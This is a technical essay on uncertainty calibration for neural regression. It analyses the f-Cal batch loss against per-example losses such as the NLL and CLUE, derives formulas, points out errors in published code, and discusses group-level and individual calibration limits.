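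Regier's ablation tests this more directly for regression, because it kept the per-example loss and changed only the residuals. Regier also ranked each true value among samples from the predicted distribution, a sampled version of the probability integral transform. For Gaussian outputs, the largest gap between the distribution of these ranks and a uniform one was 0.002 with held-out residuals and 0.017 with residuals from labels used to train the mean networks. So the NLL can produce good calibration on new data, at least on average over all cases. The problem was favourable, though, because the true distributions were Gaussian with the same variance everywhere.

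Bhatt and colleagues' own results also count against the general claim. In an appendix, they train a detector on KITTI with the same NLL in two ways and measure how far the standardised residuals are from a standard normal distribution. The distance was 0.227 when the NLL trained the whole network, but 0.005 when it trained only the variance output. The two versions of f-Cal scored 0.003 and 0.005. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, f-Cal was clearly better on this measure, with distances below 0.0004, against 0.002 when the NLL trained only the variance output and 0.121 when it trained the whole network. In these comparisons, which parts of the network the loss trained mattered much more than whether the loss was a sum of per-example terms.

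Nor does f-Cal rely on a batch constraint alone. Its total loss is

$$(1-\lambda)\,R + \lambda\,L_{\text{batch}},$$

where $R$ is an ordinary per-example loss and $\lambda$ sets the balance. In the detection and depth experiments, training also started from weights that the NLL had already trained. Some of what the final network had learned about which inputs are uncertain may therefore come from a per-example loss.

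### A penalty on each example's squared error

Feng and colleagues took the opposite view of calibration and saw an advantage in treating every detection separately. They reason that the stated variance of a calibrated Gaussian should match the squared error for every sample. Their calibration loss penalises the difference,

$$L_{\text{calib}} = \big\lVert \sigma^2 - (y-\mu)^2 \big\rVert,$$

and they add it to the NLL with a weight $\lambda$. Here $\sigma^2$ and $(y-\mu)^2$ are lists of six numbers, one for each variable that describes the box: two for its orientation, two for its position, and the logarithms of its length and width. Post-hoc corrections, they argue, improve the uncertainty only over a dataset as a whole, whereas this penalty encourages better uncertainty for each detection.

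Bhatt and colleagues object that this is a "local view", and that the distribution of all the errors can still be wrong when individual samples look well calibrated. They are right about the stated target, because a network that met it exactly would have $z = \pm1$ for every example, the same non-Gaussian solution as before. For a calibrated Gaussian, the squared error equals the variance only on average.

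On new images, no network can meet the target, because it would have to predict the exact size of its own error. It must output one variance for all the cases it cannot tell apart, and the variance that minimizes the loss depends on the norm, which Feng and colleagues do not specify. Consider one output with Gaussian errors of variance $\sigma^2$ and unlimited data. An absolute penalty is lowest at the median of the squared errors, which is $0.455\,\sigma^2$ because the square of a standard normal variable has a median of 0.455. The predicted standard deviation is then $0.67\,\sigma$, so a nominal 95% interval extends only 1.32 true standard deviations to either side and contains about 81% of the labels. A squared penalty is lowest at the mean of the squared errors, which is the true variance $\sigma^2$.

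| Loss used alone | Best stated variance | Best stated deviation | $m$ | Coverage of nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | $\sigma^2$ | $\sigma$ | 1.00 | 95% |
| Absolute penalty on the variance | $0.455\,\sigma^2$ | $0.67\,\sigma$ | 2.20 | 81% |
| Squared penalty on the variance | $\sigma^2$ | $\sigma$ | 1.00 | 95% |
| Squared penalty on the standard deviation (*Likelihood Annealing*) | $0.637\,\sigma^2$ | $0.80\,\sigma$ | 1.57 | 88% |

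All four losses are per-example, and two of them have no bias. The other two produce overconfidence because of the penalty they use, and changing that penalty removes the overconfidence without comparing examples across a batch. If Feng and colleagues used the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole list, the result falls between the median and the mean, assuming independent errors of equal size, and would still be somewhat overconfident.

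Adding the NLL reduces the bias by an amount that depends on the size of the errors. With an absolute penalty and $\lambda = 1$, the stated variance that minimizes the loss is about 25% too small when the errors have a standard deviation of 1 m, but less than 1% too small when the standard deviation is 10 cm. The penalty shrinks with the square of the errors, whereas the NLL's effect depends on the ratio of stated to actual variance, so it is equally strong at every scale. The squared penalty also weights examples by their squared errors, so a few distant objects or wrong labels can dominate it. Feng and colleagues still found that the calibration loss reduced calibration error in their tests, which suggests that any bias it introduced was smaller than the miscalibration it removed.

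### A recent relative: CLUE

Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *CLUE*, use a squared penalty and explicitly avoid comparing whole distributions. For regression, their loss for one example is

$$\alpha\,e^2 + (1-\alpha)\,(e^2-u)^2,$$

where $e$ is the prediction error, $u$ is the stated variance and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. They define calibration as a match between $u$ and the average squared error over all the cases with that value of $u$. With unlimited data and fixed means, the squared penalty has its minimum there. The definition concerns the variance only, so it places no condition on the shape of the errors.

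For regression, CLUE runs the network 20 times with Monte Carlo dropout and uses the spread of the predictions as $u$, without a separate variance output. The loss trains $u$ to match the whole error, including label noise. Mendes and colleagues tested CLUE on three tabular datasets, and the table compares it with their network trained on the NLL.

| Dataset | Training | Mean squared error | ECE | Test NLL |
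|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York taxi fares | CLUE | 16.9 | 0.02 | 2.33 |
| | NLL | 37.0 | 0.10 | 3.75 |
| Million Song | CLUE | 112.9 | 0.09 | 3.77 |
| | NLL | 134.8 | 0.11 | 8.19 |
| Boston house prices | CLUE | 15.3 | 0.02 | 2.08 |
| | NLL | 18.1 | 0.01 | 3.08 |

CLUE did not train on the NLL, but it had the better test NLL on all three datasets and the lower ECE on two. This is some evidence that a per-example loss can improve calibration, but the comparison also reflects accuracy. On the taxi data, the network trained with the NLL had about twice the squared error of one trained with squared error alone (18.4), so its predicted mean was poor. CLUE's test NLL on the taxi data also depended on the number of runs, falling from 4.48 with 5 runs to 1.89 with 50. Mendes and colleagues did not test box edges or depths, where 20 runs per image would take a lot of computation.

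The penalty can also affect the mean, because it contains the error. Whenever $e^2$ is smaller than $u$, the penalty falls as the prediction gets worse. For Gaussian noise with variance $v$, the penalty alone is minimised by a biased mean once $u$ exceeds $3v$. The first term of the loss counteracts this, and the penalty does not favour a biased mean once $u$ has reached its correct value.

### What a batch-level term can still change

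The strong claim about per-example losses fails, but a batch-level term can still be useful, partly because the NLL is not very sensitive to small errors in scale. By the formula above, the NLL exceeds its minimum over $c$ by $(m-1-\log m)/2$, which is 0.81 for $m = 4$ but only 0.002 for $m = 1.1$. In Regier's experiments on the first synthetic problem, rescaling the standard deviations by one factor, chosen on newly simulated data, brought $m$ from 1.095 to 1.002. This improved the log-likelihood by only 0.42 over 200 outputs, almost exactly what the formula predicts. If other parts of the training objective push the scale slightly off, the NLL corrects the error only weakly, and a batch term with a large weight can hold $m$ closer to 1.

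A batch term can also depend on the shape of the error distribution. Suppose 90% of a network's errors have a standard deviation of 1 m and 10% have one of 3 m, and the network cannot distinguish the two kinds of case. Minimizing the NLL then gives a predicted standard deviation of 1.34 m for all of them. As a result, $m = 1$ and the nominal 95% interval contains 95% of the labels, but the nominal 50% interval contains about 59%. Comparing the pooled residuals with a Gaussian would detect the mismatch, but could not correct it by changing the shape of the output, which is still a Gaussian. A more flexible output distribution can fit such errors with an ordinary per-example NLL.

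The two kinds of loss also behave differently during training. The NLL keeps reducing the variance of a memorised example even when the overall scale is right. By contrast, a simple batch penalty, $(m-1)^2$, has a gradient with respect to $\log\sigma_i^2$ proportional to $-(m-1)\,z_i^2$, which vanishes for every example once $m = 1$ and is always zero for a perfectly memorised label. Such a penalty might slow the collapse of individual variances. A penalty on the shape of the pooled residuals would also rule out the solution in which every $z_i$ is $\pm1$. But a flexible enough network could still fit variances that make the training residuals look Gaussian without learning which inputs are uncertain. Even a genuine match over a batch can hide errors that cancel between groups.

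None of this enlarges the residuals. Bhatt and colleagues present f-Cal's lack of need for held-out data as an advantage, but it means the batch term uses residuals from the same labels that train the mean. In the linear regression with 500 parameters and 1,000 labels, once least squares has fitted the mean, a batch penalty on $m$ gives the same stated variance as the NLL, so $m$ is again 3 on fresh labels. Fitting the variance to held-out labels instead brings $m$ to 1 on new data with either loss.

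## The f-Cal loss, step by step

A batch-level loss measures how far a set of residuals is from the distribution it should follow. Bhatt and colleagues use a measure from the family of f-divergences, which gives f-Cal its name, and combine it with the loss that already trains the detector or depth network.

### f-divergences and the KL divergence

Take two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with densities $p$ and $q$, and a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$. The f-divergence between them is

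$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q) = \int q(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right) dx.$$

Where the densities agree, the ratio is 1 and the integrand is zero. The total cannot be negative, because the average of the ratio under $Q$ is 1 and a convex function's average is never below its value at the average. Each choice of $f$ gives a different measure. With $f(t) = |t-1|/2$ the result is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same event. With $f(t) = t\log t$ it is the KL divergence,

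$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \int p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx.$$

The divergence depends on the order of its arguments. For the overconfident camera, it is 0.81 from the actual to the stated distribution and 0.32 in the opposite direction.

These formulas don't work directly on a batch of residuals, which is a list of numbers without a density. Treated as a distribution, a list of 1,000 residuals puts probability 1/1,000 on each observed value and none anywhere else, while a Gaussian gives every single value probability zero. The KL divergence between the two is infinite and the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. Since both values are the same for a calibrated network and a hopeless one, an optimiser could learn nothing from them. f-Cal therefore fits a smooth distribution to the batch first and compares the fitted density with the target density. The price is that the comparison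 can only see what survives the fit. (Maximum mean discrepancy, a rival measure, works on samples without fitting anything.)

### The Wasserstein distance

Bhatt and colleagues report that the KL divergence and the Wasserstein distance both worked for them. Only the KL divergence is an f-divergence, although Bhatt's master's thesis, *Variational Aleatoric Uncertainty Calibration in Neural Regression* (2021), calls both measures f-divergences. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. f-Cal uses the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest possible average squared distance moved.

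An f-divergence depends only on the ratio of the densities, not on the distance between values. If two distributions don't overlap, their total variation distance is 1 whether they are 1 m or 100 m apart. For two narrow peaks, the squared Wasserstein distance is about 1 m² in the first case and 10,000 m² in the second. Unlike an f-divergence, it also changes with the units.

The Wasserstein distance does not strictly need a fitted distribution either. One could sort the residuals and compare each with the matching quantile of the target. f-Cal fits a Gaussian for both measures, which reduces each to a short formula.

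### The algorithm

For Gaussian outputs, one training step runs as follows.

1. Run the network on a batch and compute $z_i = (y_i-\mu_i)/\sigma_i$ for each of its $N$ outputs.
2. Pick $K$ of these residuals at random, without repeats, and add up their squares. Call the sum $q$.
3. Put the residuals back and repeat, until there are $H$ sums $q_1,\dots,q_H$.
4. Compute the mean $\bar q$ and the variance $s^2$ of the $H$ sums.
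5. Compare a Gaussian that has this mean and variance with one that has mean $K$ and variance $2K$.
6. Combine the result with the task loss and update the weights.

The target in step 5 comes from the chi-squared distribution. If the stated distributions are correct, every $z_i^2$ has mean 1 and variance 2, so a sum of $K$ independent ones has mean $K$ and variance $2K$. By the central limit theorem, this sum is nearly Gaussian when $K$ is large, and Bhatt and colleagues rely on this for $K > 50$. They describe the sums as optional, since one could also match the $z_i$ to a standard normal, but found that summing could make training more stable. Their pseudocode describes step 4 as fitting a chi-squared distribution, but the code computes a mean and a variance, which amounts to fitting a Gaussian.

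The random choice in step 2 has no gradient, but the squared residuals do, so the loss changes the $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ of every residual that entered a sum. If the residuals are too large on average, the network can raise $\sigma$ or move $\mu$ closer to the label. If they are too small, it can lower $\sigma$, but it can also move $\mu$ away from the label, a weakness the CLUE penalty shares.

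Bhatt points out that a network with very large errors and equally large stated deviations would satisfy the batch term. The task loss has to prevent this. Its weight is $1-\lambda$, also in the version that Bhatt and colleagues published at a robotics conference in 2022. For detection, the task loss is the NLL. For depth, they keep the base network's loss, which compares the logarithms of predicted and measured depths, and add $\lambda$ times the batch term. The base network's loss does not contain $\sigma$, so once the NLL has supplied the starting weights, only the batch term trains a depth network's stated uncertainty.

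### The closed forms

With two Gaussians, both measures need only the means and variances. The Wasserstein version of the loss is

$$W = (\bar q-K)^2 + \left(s-\sqrt{2K}\right)^2,$$

and the KL version is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac12\log\frac{2K}{s^2} + \frac{s^2+(\bar q-K)^2}{4K} - \frac12.$$

This second formula is the KL divergence from the fitted Gaussian to the target, as in the main text of *f-Cal*. The appendix uses the same formula but swaps the names, calling the Gaussian with mean $K$ and variance $2K$ the "proposal" and the fitted one the "target". A reader who derived the KL divergence from the appendix's labels would get the opposite direction and a different loss.

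The appendix also writes out both formulas, with errors that would matter more in code. The mean lacks the division by $H$, and the KL formula has $2K$ instead of $s^2$ in the numerator of the second term, so the loss would keep falling as $s$ grows at a fixed mean. Bhatt repeats these errors and, in an introductory chapter, gives the KL divergence between two Gaussians with a minus sign in front of the squared difference of means, so a larger difference would lower the divergence. The published Wasserstein code uses the compact formula, which is correct.

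In that code, which Bhatt and colleagues also show on their project page, $K$ is 75 and $H$ is 100. The appendix assumes batches of more than 1,000 outputs. Batches that large are easy to get in detection, where each image yields hundreds of candidate boxes, and even easier in depth estimation.

### The loss for known errors in scale

For $K = 75$, the target has mean 75 and variance 150, or a standard deviation of 12.25. Suppose that the errors are Gaussian and centred on zero, and that the network states a standard deviation of 0.7 times the actual one for every output. The residuals are then $1/0.7$ times too large, and $m = 1/0.49 \approx 2.04$. With a large batch and many sums, $\bar q$ is about 153.1 and $s$ about 25.0. The Wasserstein loss is

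$$(153.1-75)^2 + (25.0-12.25)^2 \approx 6{,}094 + 162 = 6{,}256.$$

The table repeats the calculation for other errors in scale. Its last column shows how far the NLL per output is above its minimum.

| Stated σ / actual σ | $m$ | $\bar q$ | $s$ | Wasserstein | KL | Excess NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.04 | 153.1 | 25.0 | 6,256 | 21.2 | 0.164 |
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 92.6 | 15.1 | 318 | 1.08 | 0.012 |
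| 1 | 1.00 | 75.0 | 12.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/0.9 | 0.81 | 60.8 | 9.9 | 208 | 0.72 | 0.010 |
| 1/0.7 | 0.49 | 36.8 | 6.0 | 1,502 | 5.2 | 0.102 |

Both versions penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence. Predicting 0.7 times the actual standard deviation incurs about four times the penalty of overestimating it by the same factor, compared with 1.6 times for the NLL. The asymmetry arises because the loss uses $z^2$, which has no upper limit but cannot fall below zero.

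The three columns also have very different sizes. The KL version divides the squared gap between the means by $4K = 300$, so the Wasserstein version is roughly 300 times as strong at the same $\lambda$. Even the KL version is large compared with the NLL. When the stated deviations are 10% too small, the KL penalty is 1.08, while the NLL penalty is 0.012. The choice of $\lambda$ determines how strongly f-Cal influences the overall scale, and it also affects accuracy.

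### Outputs that are not Gaussian

Bhatt lists as a limitation that f-Cal needs a family of distributions with a standard member, to which every prediction can be reduced, and with a formula for the divergence. In a later appendix, Bhatt and colleagues remove most of this restriction with the probability integral transform. With $S_i$ as the stated cumulative distribution function for output $i$, the residual becomes

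$$z_i = \Phi^{-1}\big(S_i(y_i)\big).$$

The inverse normal function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns the uniform values of a calibrated network into standard normal ones, so the sums of squares and the two closed forms still apply. The stated function only has to be continuous and differentiable.

Their example is the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. With centre $\mu$ and scale $b$, its cumulative distribution function is

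$$S(y) = \begin{cases}\tfrac12\, e^{(y-\mu)/b} & \text{if } y\le\mu,\\[2pt] 1-\tfrac12\, e^{-(y-\mu)/b} & \text{if } y>\mu.\end{cases}$$

The published code computes the lower branch correctly but multiplies the upper branch by an extra 0.5, so the upper branch runs from 0.25 to 0.5 instead of from 0.5 to 1. A label just above $\mu$ gets $z = -0.67$ instead of about 0. As the label moves further above $\mu$, $z$ approaches 0, so the worst underestimates would look like perfect predictions.

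For a network with correct Laplace distributions, this code would give $m \approx 0.57$, because labels below the centre contribute an average $z^2$ of 1, the correct value, while those above it contribute only 0.14. This low $m$ would look like underconfidence, so the loss would push the network towards smaller scales and make a calibrated network overconfident. Deleting the factor fixes the error.

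To avoid infinite values, the code also deliberately limits $S_i(y_i)$ to the range from 0.0000002 to 0.9999998, which keeps $z$ within about 5.1 of zero. Clipped values pass no gradient. Even with the branch repaired, this loss would therefore not correct the output for a label more than about 15 stated scales from the centre, although overconfidence is most extreme in those cases.

### What the sums actually match

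Although the target is a chi-squared distribution, f-Cal doesn't check whether the squared residuals follow one. Let $v$ be the variance of the values $z_i^2$ in the batch. If $H$ is very large and $N$ is much larger than $K$, the sums have mean $\bar q = Km$ and variance $s^2 = Kv$. Substituting these into the closed forms gives

$$W = K^2(m-1)^2 + K\left(\sqrt v-\sqrt2\right)^2,$$

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac K4(m-1)^2 + \frac12\left(\frac v2-1-\log\frac v2\right).$$

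So the loss depends on the batch only through $m$ and $v$. It is zero when $m = 1$ and $v = 2$, that is, when the average of $z^2$ is 1 and the average of $z^4$ is 3. Drawing more sums from the same batch only removes noise.

A larger $K$ doesn't help either. By the central limit theorem, which also justifies the Gaussian target, a sum of many squares is nearly Gaussian whatever distribution the squares have. Only the sum's mean and variance still depend on that distribution, so the rest of the distribution's shape can't be recovered from the sum.

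Squaring also removes the sign of each residual. Suppose the residuals follow a half-normal distribution, which is the distribution of the absolute value of a standard normal variable. Every label then lies above the predicted mean, so a depth network would place every surface too close. The squared residuals still have exactly the same distribution as the square of a standard normal variable, so the loss is zero. The task loss has to correct this bias because the batch term does not penalize it.

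The simpler version fits a Gaussian to the $z_i$ without sums and compares it with a standard normal. It misses different kinds of miscalibration than the version with sums. This table gives the Wasserstein loss of both versions for four kinds of residual.

| Residuals | Fit to $z$ | Fit to sums of $z^2$, $K = 75$ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 0 | 0 |
| Half-normal, all errors on one side | 0.79 | 0 |
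| $+1$ and $-1$ in equal numbers | 0 | 150 |
| 0 in two thirds of cases, $\pm\sqrt3$ in the rest | 0 | 0 |

A very flexible network trained with the NLL reaches the solution in the third row. Matching the sums penalises this solution, and the penalty is unbounded in the KL version because $v = 0$. This is an advantage over both the NLL and the simpler fit. In the last row, with equal numbers of $+\sqrt3$ and $-\sqrt3$, the first four moments match those of a Gaussian and both versions of the loss are zero. But the nominal 90% interval, which extends 1.64 stated deviations to either side, contains only two thirds of the labels.

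The two conditions don't have equal weight in $W$. When the residuals are Gaussian but wrongly scaled, the first term makes up $K/(K+2)$ of the total, or 97% for $K = 75$. In that case the Wasserstein version is approximately the simple penalty $(m-1)^2$ multiplied by 5,625.

When the errors are not Gaussian, the conditions can conflict. In the earlier mixture, 90% of the errors have a standard deviation of 1 m and 10% have a standard deviation of 3 m. Stating $\sigma = 1.34$ m for every output gives $m = 1$ but $v \approx 7.3$, because a few residuals are very large. Raising $\sigma$ shrinks all the residuals, which brings $v$ closer to 2 but lowers $m$ below 1. The Wasserstein version of the loss is lowest at $m \approx 0.96$ and the KL version at $m \approx 0.94$, so with heavy-tailed errors the batch term alone leads to slight underconfidence.

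Since only $m$ and $v$ matter, one could skip the random sums and compute both directly from all $N$ residuals. This would have the same target and less noise. Bhatt says the randomness helps the network capture the true noise in the data, but the ablations in the thesis vary the noise distribution and $K$, and do not compare random sums with direct moments.

### The ablation on K

Bhatt and colleagues trained networks with different values of $K$ and found better calibration when $K$ was above 50. They attribute the difference to the central limit theorem, since a sum of few squares is visibly skewed and a Gaussian describes it poorly. Bhatt says the problem occurs when $K$ is below 30.

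The explanation doesn't fit the loss very well. The closed forms compare only means and variances, and a chi-squared distribution with $K$ degrees of freedom has mean $K$ and variance $2K$ for every $K$, not just large ones. Even with $K = 5$, a calibrated network would match the target in a large batch.

Changing $K$ also changes the strength of the loss and the noise in the estimate of $m$. The Wasserstein version weights $(m-1)^2$ by $K^2$, which falls from 5,625 at $K = 75$ to 100 at $K = 10$, so with the same $\lambda$ the task loss would dominate much more. With $H = 100$, each step draws 7,500 residuals at $K = 75$ but only 1,000 at $K = 10$, so the estimate of $m$ is less precise there. If $\lambda$ and $H$ stayed fixed in the ablation, either change could have produced the result. Adjusting $\lambda$ to keep the weight on $(m-1)^2$ constant would separate these effects from the shape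 of the sums.

### Finite batches

The formulas in $m$ and $v$ assume a batch much larger than $K$. Because each sum uses a residual at most once, two sums from a small batch share many of their terms and differ less than independent sums. In a batch of $N$ outputs, the expected variance of the sums is multiplied by $1-K/N$. With 1,000 outputs and $K = 75$, the expected variance for a calibrated network is about 139 instead of 150, which adds only about 0.2 to the Wasserstein loss. With 100 outputs, it drops to 37.5. With $N = K$, all the sums are identical, so their variance is zero for any network.

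This is one reason f-Cal suits tasks with many outputs per image. A network that locates one object per image outputs only two coordinates each time, so it would need 500 images to reach 1,000 outputs. Bhatt acknowledges that tasks with few outputs per image need much larger batches and therefore more computation.

Chance variation in $m$ matters more than the shared terms. In a batch of $N$ independent outputs from a calibrated network, $m$ has a variance of $2/N$, so the squared gap between $Km$ and $K$ has an expected value of

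$$\frac{2K^2}{N} = \frac{2\times 75^2}{1{,}000} = 11.25.$$

Using only 100 sums adds about another 1.4. A calibrated network has a Wasserstein loss of over 11 on a typical batch of 1,000 outputs. A network whose stated deviations are all 2% wrong would have about the same loss on an unlimited batch. Below that level, the loss on one batch is a poor measure of calibration.

### Why the gradients are biased

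Chance variation is harmless for the NLL because it averages out over many batches. The NLL of a dataset is an average over examples, so the gradient from a random batch equals, on average, the gradient for the whole dataset. The variation does not average out for f-Cal, which squares a batch average, because the average of these squares over many batches differs from the square of the overall average.

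Suppose a dataset consists of two equal batches, one with $m = 0.9$ and one with $m = 1.1$. For the whole dataset $m = 1$, so the term $K^2(m-1)^2$ and its gradient are both zero. Each batch on its own, however, has a loss of about 56. If $\log\sigma^2$ shifts by the same amount for every output, the gradient of the loss with respect to that shift is $-2K^2(m-1)\,m$, which is $+1{,}012.5$ for the first batch and $-1{,}237.5$ for the second. These average $-112.5$ rather than zero, so gradient descent would raise $\sigma$ even though the overall scale is already right.

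In general, the expected squared gap over random batches is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(m_B-1)^2\big] = (m-1)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(m_B),$$

where $m_B$ is the mean squared z in one batch and $m$ its average over batches. Training on batches minimises both terms, and the network can reduce the variance by shrinking all its residuals. For independent Gaussian errors, the best compromise is $m = N/(N+2)$. That is 0.998 for 1,000 outputs, which nobody would notice, but 0.91 for 20.

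However, outputs from the same image are not independent. Motion blur can increase the errors of thousands of pixels at once, so a batch of a few images may vary as much as a small batch of independent outputs. In an extreme case, each batch consists of one image, and half of the images have $m_B = 0.5$ and half have $m_B = 1.5$ because the network cannot recognise the harder ones. Over the whole dataset $m = 1$, but the batch loss is lowest when every $z^2$ is multiplied by 0.8, which makes the stated deviations about 12% too large. Bhatt and colleagues assume that the examples in each batch are independent, so their derivation does not cover this case.

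*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026), a later paper on calibrating classifiers, deals with the same problem explicitly. Its loss penalises the distance between the average prediction for the training images and the average for images of a different kind, among cases with similar stated confidence. This distance is a nonlinear function of the averages, and Dong, Jiang and Yang prove that computing it batch by batch biases the gradient. They instead store the averages as separate variables that training updates gradually from batch to batch, so the loss no longer depends on a single batch's estimate. In their ablation, this version was more stable and better calibrated in most settings than the direct calculation.

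A similar correction for f-Cal would replace $m_B$ in the gradient's factor $(m_B-1)$ with a running average of $m$ over recent batches. The published algorithm computes its statistics from each batch separately, so the only ways to reduce its bias are to use larger batches and more varied images within them.

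## What a matched batch can still hide

Pooled residuals can match a standard normal distribution closely, or even exactly, while the stated uncertainties are wrong for whole groups of images or contain no information about the image. The f-Cal loss compares only two moments of the pooled residuals with their targets. A finer measure could compare the whole distribution, and a larger batch would reduce the noise, but neither change would rule out these failures.

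### Errors that cancel between groups

Suppose that half of the cars in a dataset are partly hidden (occluded) and half are fully visible. All errors are Gaussian with mean zero. For occluded cars, the true variance is 1.2 times the stated one, and for visible cars it is 0.8 times the stated one. The squared residuals average 1.2 in one group and 0.8 in the other, so $m = 1$. A Gaussian residual with variance $r$ has an average $z^4$ of $3r^2$, so the variance of $z^2$ over the pooled cases is

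$$v = 3\times\frac{1.2^2+0.8^2}{2} - 1^2 = 2.12,$$

compared with 2 for a calibrated network. In a batch of $N$ independent residuals from a calibrated network, the estimate of $v$ has a standard error of about $\sqrt{56/N}$, or 0.24 for $N = 1{,}000$. The excess of 0.12 is half a standard error, so a batch of this size would not reveal it. About 15,600 independent residuals would be necessary for the excess to reach two standard errors.

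| True variance / stated variance (occluded, visible) | $m$ | $v$ | Excess of $v$ in standard errors, $N = 1{,}000$ | Coverage of nominal 90% interval (occluded, visible) | Coverage overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.0 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 90%, 90% | 90% |
| 1.2, 0.8 | 1 | 2.12 | 0.5 | 87%, 93% | 90% |
| 1.5, 0.5 | 1 | 2.75 | 3.2 | 82%, 98% | 90% |

With factors of 1.5 and 0.5, $v$ is about three standard errors too high, which a careful check would detect, but the overall coverage of the 90% interval still does not reveal the problem. f-Cal would hardly respond either. With $K = 75$, these group errors add 0.13 and 4.5 to its Wasserstein loss, while chance variation alone gives a calibrated network a loss of over 11 on a batch of 1,000.

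The NLL can correct such errors if one of the network's features indicates occlusion, as in the earlier example of distant cars. Here the gradient with respect to that feature's weight is $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12\times(1-1.2) = -0.05$, so gradient descent raises the stated variance for occluded cars. f-Cal's main term, $(m-1)^2$, has zero gradient because $m = 1$. The f-Cal detector keeps the NLL in its total loss, but in the depth network only the loss's weak dependence on $v$ counteracts errors that cancel between groups.

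### A forecast that ignores the image

Residuals can match exactly even when the predictions are uninformative, as with the depth network that predicts the overall distribution for every pixel. If distances follow a Gaussian with a mean of 30 m and a standard deviation of 10 m, this network's residuals, $z = (y-30)/10$, are exactly standard normal. Comparing pooled residuals therefore cannot distinguish it from a calibrated network that locates each car with an error of 1 m. The NLL can, because it is higher by $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ per output for the uninformative network.

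Rewarding sharpness alongside average calibration can fail to exclude such forecasts. Liu, Cai and Li (2023) give a simple example in *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods*. The input $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the outcome is uniform between 0 and $x$, so larger inputs have noisier outcomes. The task is to state an upper limit that the outcome stays below 90% of the time. The correct limit is $0.9x$.

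The limits that are lowest on average but still have 90% coverage overall are $x$ for inputs up to 0.9 and zero for the rest. Covering a low-noise input completely adds little length, and the reduction comes from leaving the noisiest tenth of the inputs uncovered. The table compares this solution with the correct limit and with a constant one. Its last column is the pinball loss, a per-example loss for quantiles. At the 90% level, the loss is 0.9 times the gap between the outcome and the limit when the outcome is above the limit, and 0.1 times the gap when it is below.

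| Stated limit | Coverage, $x \le 0.9$ | Coverage, $x > 0.9$ | Coverage overall | Average limit | Average pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9x$ (correct) | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.450 | 0.023 |
| $x$ up to 0.9, then 0 | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.405 | 0.063 |
| 0.588 for every input | 93% | 62% | 90% | 0.588 | 0.047 |

The sharpest solution has a higher pinball loss than the constant limit, which ignores the input. In a driving dataset, the noisiest tenth might be the distant or occluded cars, for which a warning matters most. Preferring the sharpest calibrated forecast is therefore safe only if calibration means more than correct coverage on average. The pinball loss avoids this problem because its expected value at each input is lowest at that input's own quantile, as Liu and colleagues point out.

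### Calibration for every single image

These failures would disappear if the network were calibrated for each image separately. For each image, $u = F(y)$ would then be uniformly distributed as $y$ varies over the labels that image could have received. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020) call this individual calibration in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*. An ordinary network always gives the same output for the same image, so it can meet this requirement only by predicting the true distribution of that image's labels, which is the standard in the thought experiment with many labellers.

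Zhao and colleagues prove that no test on a finite dataset can confirm individual calibration for such a network. In an alternative world, each possible image could have one fixed label, drawn in advance from the distribution of labels for that image. Because no image occurs twice in the dataset, data from a randomly chosen world of this kind have the same distribution as the real data. A test that accepts the network with probability $\kappa$ on real data must therefore accept it with probability $\kappa$ on average over the alternative worlds, and with at least that probability in some of them.

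But in all of those worlds the network is far from individually calibrated. For any given image, $u$ always takes the same value, whereas individual calibration requires it to be uniform between 0 and 1. The Wasserstein distance between a single point and that uniform distribution is at least 1/4. A training algorithm that guaranteed individual calibration would itself amount to a test, so no such algorithm can exist without further assumptions.

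The same construction rules out a guarantee of calibration on every large group of images. In an alternative world, the images can be split into those whose fixed label is at or above the stated median and those whose label is below it. At least one of these groups contains half of all images or more, and within it $u$ stays on one side of 0.5. A test can still check calibration on groups chosen in advance, such as occluded cars, distant cars and night scenes, provided that each has enough labels.

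Liu and colleagues object that the proof relies on an unsuitable measure. If an image has only one possible label, even a forecast of the true distribution has a distance of at least 1/4, so a large distance does not show that a forecast is bad. But Zhao and colleagues note that the labels in the alternative worlds can have a small spread instead, which weakens the objection because the true distribution would then pass while the network would still fail.

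Liu and colleagues offer a more useful reply by assuming that the quantiles of the error change only gradually as the input changes. They train a network to predict the mean, then estimate the quantile at a new input from the network's errors on nearby held-out examples. With $n$ held-out examples and $d$ input dimensions, the mean squared error of the estimated quantile falls in proportion to $n^{-2/(d+2)}$, apart from logarithmic factors. They also show that no method can achieve a faster rate for all problems of this kind.

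The rate depends heavily on $d$. Halving the squared error takes 4 times as many examples with 2 input dimensions but about 65,500 times as many with 30, and an image has far more than 30. Zhao and colleagues had rejected smoothness assumptions for this reason and because such assumptions are hard to verify. The positive result is therefore relevant to perception only if a few features, such as distance and occlusion, capture most of what determines the error.

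### Randomised forecasts

Zhao and colleagues avoid their own impossibility result by giving the network a random number $r$ between 0 and 1 along with the input, so that its stated distribution depends on both. Individual calibration then requires $u$ to be uniform over the random numbers and labels together, which is a weaker requirement than uniformity over the labels alone.

A single label is then enough for a useful check. If the label always lies at the predicted $r$-quantile, so that $u = r$, then $u$ is uniform for that input because $r$ is. For a car at 20 m and a predicted $\sigma$ of 1 m, the network should predict a mean of about 18.7 m when $r = 0.9$ and about 21.3 m when $r = 0.1$. The training loss averages $|u_i - r_i|$ over the examples, so it is a per-example loss, although its goal is stricter than marginal calibration.

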